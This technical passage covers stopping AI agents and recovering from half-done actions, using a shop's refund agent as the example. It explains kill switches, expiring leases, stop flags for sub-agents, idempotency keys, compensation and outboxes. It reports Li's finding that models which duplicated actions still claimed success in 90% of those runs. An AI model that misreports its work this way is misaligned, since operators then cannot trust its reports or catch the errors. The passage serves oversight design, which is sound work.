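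If a gateway holds the only payment key, the shop can block the agent there. Revoking the key at the payment provider also stops every other program that uses it, so each agent should have its own key.

Revoking credentials too early can make background work harder to stop. MCP servers must check the caller's permissions on every request about a task. A harness with a revoked token may therefore be unable to cancel tasks it started earlier, while the server continues to work on them. The shop could avoid this by stopping the agent in the following order:

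1. Set the gateway to refuse new refunds from the agent.
2. Stop the harness's loop, so that the agent doesn't look for another route.
3. Cancel the background tasks, from the staff page if necessary.
4. Revoke the agent's tokens and keys.
5. Check the payment provider's books for refunds that were already in flight.

If the gateway itself may be at fault, the shop should revoke the payment key first, even though some tasks will then be harder to cancel.

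### Permissions that expire

A stop signal can fail to arrive, so the shop can give the agent a permission, called a lease, that soon expires unless another program renews it. For the refund agent, a monitoring program could renew a 10-second lease every three seconds. The renewals end if an employee presses "stop", the monitor crashes or the network fails. The refund server then refuses new refunds within 10 seconds.

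If the stop works only by ending the renewals, the length of the lease, *L*, replaces the delays for delivering and checking the signal:

*N* ≤ *r*(*d_1* + *L*) + *c*

With the same numbers as before, a 10-second lease allows up to 18 wrong refunds and a 60-second lease up to 43. An ordinary stop is faster when it works and allows only 14. The lease is useful as a backup because its limit still holds when the harness never receives the stop signal or fails to act on it.

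The drawback is that network failures also stop an agent that is working properly. If the connection between the monitor and the refund server failed for 15 seconds five times a day, a 10-second lease would expire every time, while a 60-second lease would last through all five failures. Short leases also require more messages. A lease renewed every three seconds needs 28,800 renewals a day for each agent.

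A brief interruption to the refund agent only makes some customers wait a little longer. As with a failed gateway, an interruption is more harmful for an agent that restarts servers, which could lose its permission during the network failure it is supposed to repair. Any agent whose permission expires between two related actions may leave its work half done.

The shop also has to decide what should renew the lease. If the harness renews it automatically, the renewals show only that the harness is running, and the agent may still be issuing wrong refunds. If an employee clicks a button every ten minutes, they may start clicking without checking, as often happens with approvals. A separate monitor that checks the number and pattern of refunds before each renewal avoids both problems, but it can detect only the patterns its developer thought of.

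### Passing a stop to sub-agents

Sub-agents multiply the number of actions that go through before a stop takes full effect. Suppose the refund agent divides its work among five sub-agents, and each pays a refund every two seconds with three calls in flight. With the same delays as before, and a check before every call, the shop would pay 2.5 refunds a second for 22 seconds, plus the 15 in flight. That makes 70 wrong refunds, or 4,200 euros.

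That calculation assumes the stop reaches every sub-agent at the same time. If each agent passes the stop on to the agents below it, the delays add up. With three levels that each check for messages every five seconds, the lowest level may keep running for up to 15 seconds after the stop reaches the top.

The agent that delegated the work may also have finished already. In OpenClaw, background work that a sub-agent has accepted continues after the turn that started it ends normally. An employee who sees an idle main agent could wrongly conclude that nothing is left to stop. OpenClaw rechecks permissions for later actions, including those of sub-agents, so revoking the original user's permissions can still block them.

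The shop could use a shared stop flag to reach all the sub-agents:

1. The harness gives each run an identifier and passes it to every sub-agent.
2. When an employee presses "stop", the staff program marks that identifier as stopped in a shared database.
3. Each harness reads the mark before it makes a tool call or starts another sub-agent.
4. The gateway also reads the mark and refuses calls from a stopped run, in case one of the harnesses doesn't check.

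Even a sub-agent that started just before the stop will find the run marked as stopped before it makes its first tool call. If the main agent instead had to message every sub-agent on a list, it could miss one that started while it was sending the messages. The gateway should read the run's identifier from a signed token, not from the unverified trace context.

The shop's flag has no effect on another company's agent. If the courier's agent is already filing a damage claim, the shop can ask the courier to cancel it, but the courier decides whether to do so. The shop can reduce this risk in advance by giving the courier's agent narrow permissions that expire soon.

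### Stop controls in law and in products

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to build high-risk AI systems that people can oversee effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to intervene or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The AI Omnibus has postponed this requirement and the Act's logging duties.

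The article sets no time limit and doesn't mention tool calls, background tasks or sub-agents. A button that only ends the harness's loop can leave the agent in an unsafe state, with background tasks still issuing refunds or a payment interrupted partway, though a provider might argue that such a button is enough. A more convincing test would be to press the button during a slow refund, with a background task and several sub-agents running, and measure the time until the last side effect.

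Some products may not have a suitable stop button. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 30 agents and found four that acted autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only documented option was to stop all agents or withdraw the whole deployment. Some of these products may have controls that their makers haven't described publicly, so a company should ask the vendor to demonstrate how to stop an agent before letting it handle payments.

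## Actions half done when a connection breaks or a stop arrives

Suppose the harness sends a refund of 60 euros on order 4417, receives no response and gives up after 30 seconds. At that moment, it can't tell which of these timelines it is in:

| Time | The payment failed | The payment is still running | The response got lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:00 | The harness sends the refund | The harness sends the refund | The harness sends the refund |
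| 14:03:02 | The server crashes before paying | The payment provider is slow | The server pays 60 euros, then the network fails |
| 14:03:30 | The harness gives up | The harness gives up | The harness gives up |
| 14:03:35 | The harness sends the refund again, and the server pays 60 euros | The harness sends the refund again, and the server pays 60 euros | The harness sends the refund again, and the server pays 60 euros |
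| 14:04:30 | Nothing more happens | The first request also pays 60 euros | Nothing more happens |
| Total paid | 60 euros | 120 euros | 120 euros |

The Model Context Protocol requires clients to resend a lost request under a new identifier, so the server treats a resent refund request as a separate refund. AWS advises developers to make their tools idempotent, so that repeating a call has no further effect.

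A dropped connection can interrupt the server's work, because on HTTP it looks the same to the server as a deliberate cancellation. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol avoided this by asking clients to cancel with an explicit message. If the server stops after paying a customer but before saving the result, it may never record the payment. The developer should allow the server to stop only before it contacts the payment provider. After that, the server should finish and save the result even if nobody is waiting. The Model Context Protocol allows this, since it asks servers to stop "as soon as practical" rather than immediately.

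A persistent channel has the same problem. If a WebSocket breaks while five refunds are in progress, the harness has five uncertain outcomes instead of one.

### Checking before trying again

The harness could check whether the refund exists on the server before sending it again. This works if only the response was lost, but a refund that is still being processed may not show up yet.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents wrongly repeat an action. The experiment simulated six services, including billing and email, and recorded every action that took effect. When an action had succeeded but its response was lost, six leading models repeated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. When the action was still running, they repeated it in 56% of runs. The models had been told to do everything exactly once, and duplicates were more common when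 that instruction was removed.

Li also proved that status checks alone can't guarantee that an action happens exactly once. Suppose a request times out at time *t_0*, and either never runs or takes effect after a delay δ. Status queries show an action only after a lag λ. If the request never runs, an agent that always completes the task within time *T* must resend it by *t_0* + *T*. When δ > *T* + λ, the agent's queries up to then return the same answers whether the request was lost or is just slow, so it resends in both cases, and the slow request's action happens twice.

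Waiting works if the provider guarantees a maximum delay Δ. The harness can then check at *t_0* + Δ + λ. If payments take at most two minutes and the provider's list is 30 seconds behind, the harness should check 150 seconds after the timeout. Few services publish such a limit, and without one, waiting gets expensive. Li tested delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours:

| Method | Tasks done exactly once | Average simulated time |
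|---|---|---|
| Check immediately | 36% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Idempotency keys that the agent attaches | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

A check that misses recent changes can be worse than no check. When the models had no way to check an action, they usually asked a person, and they created duplicates in 13% of runs. When they could check, they created duplicates in 28% to 31% of runs. They also rarely reported their mistakes, and in 90% of the runs with a duplicate they said they had completed the task.

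Software may also retry an action without the model's involvement. Li found that automatic retries cut the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%. Munjal describes five layers that each retry independently, in slides for an MCP developers' conference. If each layer makes up to three attempts, one refund call could turn into 3^5 = 243 requests.

### One key for every attempt

An idempotency key is an identifier that stays the same when the request identifier changes. The shop can add it to `issue_refund` as an argument that the harness fills in:

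1. The harness creates the key `k-7f3a`, saves it with the order number and the amount, and sends the call.
2. Instance A of the refund server adds a record to a shared database under the caller, the tool and the key. The record contains a hash of the arguments and the status "in progress". The database accepts only one record per key, so two copies of the request can't both continue.
3. Instance A passes the same key to the payment provider with the request to pay 60 euros.
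4. The provider pays, and A saves the reply, "refunded 60 euros, reference 8812", in the record.
5. The connection breaks before the reply reaches the harness.
6. The harness sends the call again with a new request identifier and the same key. The load balancer sends it to instance B.
7. Instance B finds the record, checks that the arguments match and returns the saved reply without paying again.

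If the retry arrives while A is still working, B reports that the refund is in progress. If the retry is for 90 euros under the same key, B returns a conflict error.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 Servers on AWS* includes code for a similar design. Its tools change only the database that also stores the replies, so the server can save a change and its reply in a single operation. The refund server can't do this because the payment happens at another company. If instance A crashes after the provider pays but before A saves the reply, the record stays "in progress". Instance B can repeat the request to the provider with the same key and get the original result. If the provider doesn't accept keys, someone has to check the provider's records to see whether it paid the refund.

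The server should verify the caller, then look for the key before applying the rules for new refunds. Suppose the lost response belonged to the eighth refund of the day, which brought the total to 480 euros. If B checked the daily cap before looking for the key, it would count the retry as a ninth refund and refuse it. The agent might then tell the customer that the refund had failed, although the money had already gone out.

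#### Choosing and keeping the key

The key protects the shop from duplicates only if every attempt includes it. In Li's tests, agents sent 432 delayed requests again with their original key, and none created a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those cases produced a duplicate.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models pick the right key when the prompt also contains an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna used the right key in 39 of 40 trials when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the right key every time. The test covered only four software tasks, but it suggests that the harness, not the model, should attach the key.

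Liu and colleagues also give an exact rule for when a retry is justified:

AdmitRetry(*a*; *o*, *c*) = ProtectedReplay(*a*, *c*) ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W*(*o*, *c*) [Terminal(*w*) ∧ EffectFree(*w*)]

An agent may retry an action only if a valid idempotency key protects the retry, or if the original attempt ended without any effect in every history consistent with what the agent has observed and what the tool guarantees. Retrying a refund without a key after a timeout fails this test, because the first refund may have succeeded or may still be running.

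Some systems calculate the key instead of storing it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) hashes the agent's identifier, the action's type and contents, and a time window. If each window is a clock hour and the harness recalculates the key for each attempt, a refund sent at 13:59:50 and again at 14:00:20 gets two keys and may go out twice. Two legitimate refunds of 60 euros on the same order in the same window would share a key, so the server would pay only one. A random key, created once for each intended refund and saved before the first attempt, avoids both problems.

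Servers also delete old keys. If the refund server keeps them for 24 hours and the harness crashes on Friday evening, a retry on Monday could pay the refund a second time. The server should keep keys longer than any harness might wait before retrying.

A log also needs to mark repeated replies, so that an accountant doesn't count the same payment twice. Ad Context Protocol's *Module adcp.server.idempotency*, documentation for a library that supports agents in advertising, describes a `replayed: true` mark for this.

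### Preparing an action before committing it

The shop could also split the refund into two calls. The agent calls `prepare_refund`, and the server checks the order and returns the handle `rf_93` without paying. The agent then calls `commit_refund` with that handle, and the server pays. If the first response gets lost, the harness prepares another refund and the unused one expires. If the second response gets lost, the harness repeats the call with `rf_93`, and the server returns the result of the payment it has already made. The handle works as an idempotency key issued by the server, but it requires an extra call.

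Researchers have extended this idea to whole tasks. According to Li, the case for building undo and damage limits into agent software began with GoEX, a 2024 paper by Patil and colleagues. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats all of an agent's steps on a task as one unit that takes effect only if the result meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system undoes the steps or compensates for them.

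Chen, Dong and colleagues built such a system in *Cordon* (2026). The agent changes files in a private copy, and its outgoing messages and requests wait in a list called an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the changes and the outbox together, then either applies the changes and releases the outbox or discards everything. In the researchers' own set of 45 risky tasks, Cordon stopped every harmful action before it took effect. Existing defences that they adapted for the test stopped 14.

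The researchers also ran five scripted failures three times each and checked whether the work could continue afterwards:

| Method of undoing changes | Median time to undo | Work could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 12 of 15 |

Git, the version-control program used for comparison, did badly partly because its restore command leaves new, untracked files in place. These results apply only to local files, since Cordon can't take back a payment once it has been sent.

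When a person approved every risky action, the average task took 31.35 seconds with Cordon, compared with 25.55 seconds without it. Excluding the wait for approvals, tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it, partly because Cordon ended some harmful tasks early.

### Compensating with a reverse action

An agent can roughly reverse some actions by taking a second one. Suppose the agent orders a replacement lamp and books a courier to collect the broken one, but the replacement turns out to be out of stock. The agent can cancel the courier and then the order. Computer scientists call this compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem described it in 1987 for long database operations, which they called sagas.

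*POLAR* (2026) describes two recent systems that choose the reverse actions differently. SagaLLM (2025) has a language model write the reverse actions when it plans the work. STRATUS uses a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of completed actions.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recovers from failures using a log of tool calls instead of a plan. After a failure, the system retries, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally reverses the completed calls, starting with the latest. A tool's developer can name the reverse action in an MCP annotation, `x-compensation-tool`. Otherwise, a language model looks for one.

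The researchers added three scenarios with failures that the instructions didn't mention, and ran each three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Scenario | Ordinary LangGraph agent | LangGraph agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine fails temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine fails permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

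RAC was also faster than SagaLLM. When the machine failed permanently, RAC took 58 seconds and SagaLLM took 202. But the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's code before they could run it, and three runs are too few for a reliable success rate. With GPT-5.4, none of the four systems handled the flight bookings correctly in any run.

RAC also assumes that a tool has no side effects if RAC can't find a reverse action for it. For the shop, this is dangerous because the system could leave an email or a payment unreversed and still report that it had undone everything.

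A reverse action can also fail or time out. To reverse a mistaken refund, the shop must charge the customer 60 euros, which needs permission and may fail if the card has expired. The charge also needs its own key. If the original refund is still running, the server may find nothing to reverse, and the refund then goes out anyway. The harness should therefore find out how the original action ended before it tries to reverse it. Other agents complicate the reversal, since one may already have promised the customer a delivery date for the replacement lamp.

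Few systems offer any of this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined included a way to undo changes.

### Delaying actions that nobody can undo

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives a sent email as an example of an action that can't be reversed. If the refund agent emails one customer's address to another, an apology doesn't remove the address from the second customer's inbox. An idempotency key only prevents the agent from sending the email twice.

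The shop can instead hold each email in an outbox for ten minutes, so an employee has time to delete it. The same method works for refunds. In the earlier example, the agent paid a wrong refund every two seconds and the stop arrived after 22 seconds. If the server had held each refund for 60 seconds and the stop had also cleared the outbox, no money would have gone out.

A delay helps little unless someone notices the problem in time. If the employee noticed after ten minutes, the shop would still pay 0.5 × (600 + 2 − 60) + 3 = 274 wrong refunds, compared with 304 without the delay.

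The agent must also describe a held action correctly. It should tell the customer that the shop has scheduled a refund, not that it has paid one. The daily cap has to include refunds in the outbox. Delaying an action is less useful when the agent needs the result to continue, for example when it asks the courier a question.

### Resuming after an interruption

If the harness crashes, its replacement needs a log as well as the conversation to avoid repeating actions. For each action with a side effect, the log should contain the exact arguments, the idempotency key, the time of the first attempt, any approval and the latest status. The harness must save the status "sending" before it makes the call. If it saved the status afterwards, a crash between the two steps could make a refund that had already been sent look as if it had never started.

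The new harness can then decide what to do from the last entry:

| Last entry for the refund | What may have happened | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Nothing has gone out | Check the rules again, then send it |
| Sending, with key `k-7f3a` | The payment failed, succeeded or is still running | Send it again with the same key, if the server still keeps that key |
| Held in the outbox | No money has gone out | Leave it there and don't create another |
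| Refunded, reference 8812 | The customer has the money | Give the saved result to the model |

Cordon is more cautious about commands. If a command started but the records don't show how far it got, Cordon leaves the task to a person. It resends an outgoing action only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete.

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, describe a system that businesses with many branches use in production. After a restart, the system rebuilds the task only from a saved checkpoint, and its gateway blocks repeated changes using keys tied to the task. For the riskiest tasks, a separate model checks the outcome and is not allowed to mark an uncertain result as a success. The developers report that, on their own platform, the system automatically recovered 67% of tasks that had failed at first. People may still have to deal with the remaining third.

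A deliberate stop needs different treatment from a crash. Suppose an employee stops the agent while the log entry for a payment is marked "sending". A retry with the same key can't pay twice, but if the first request never ran, the retry would make the payment after the employee had said stop. The harness should therefore not resend the call.

The refund server could offer a `cancel_refund` tool that takes the idempotency key:

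1. If the server has no record of the key, it saves the key as cancelled. If the original request arrives later, the server finds the cancelled key and refuses to pay.
2. If the server has already paid, it returns the saved reference, 8812.
3. If the provider is still processing the payment, the server reports that the outcome is uncertain and keeps checking.

The employee's screen can then show "cancelled", "already paid" or "still checking" instead of always showing "stopped". The server has to check for the key and save the cancellation in the same database operation, because otherwise another instance could start the payment between the check and the save.
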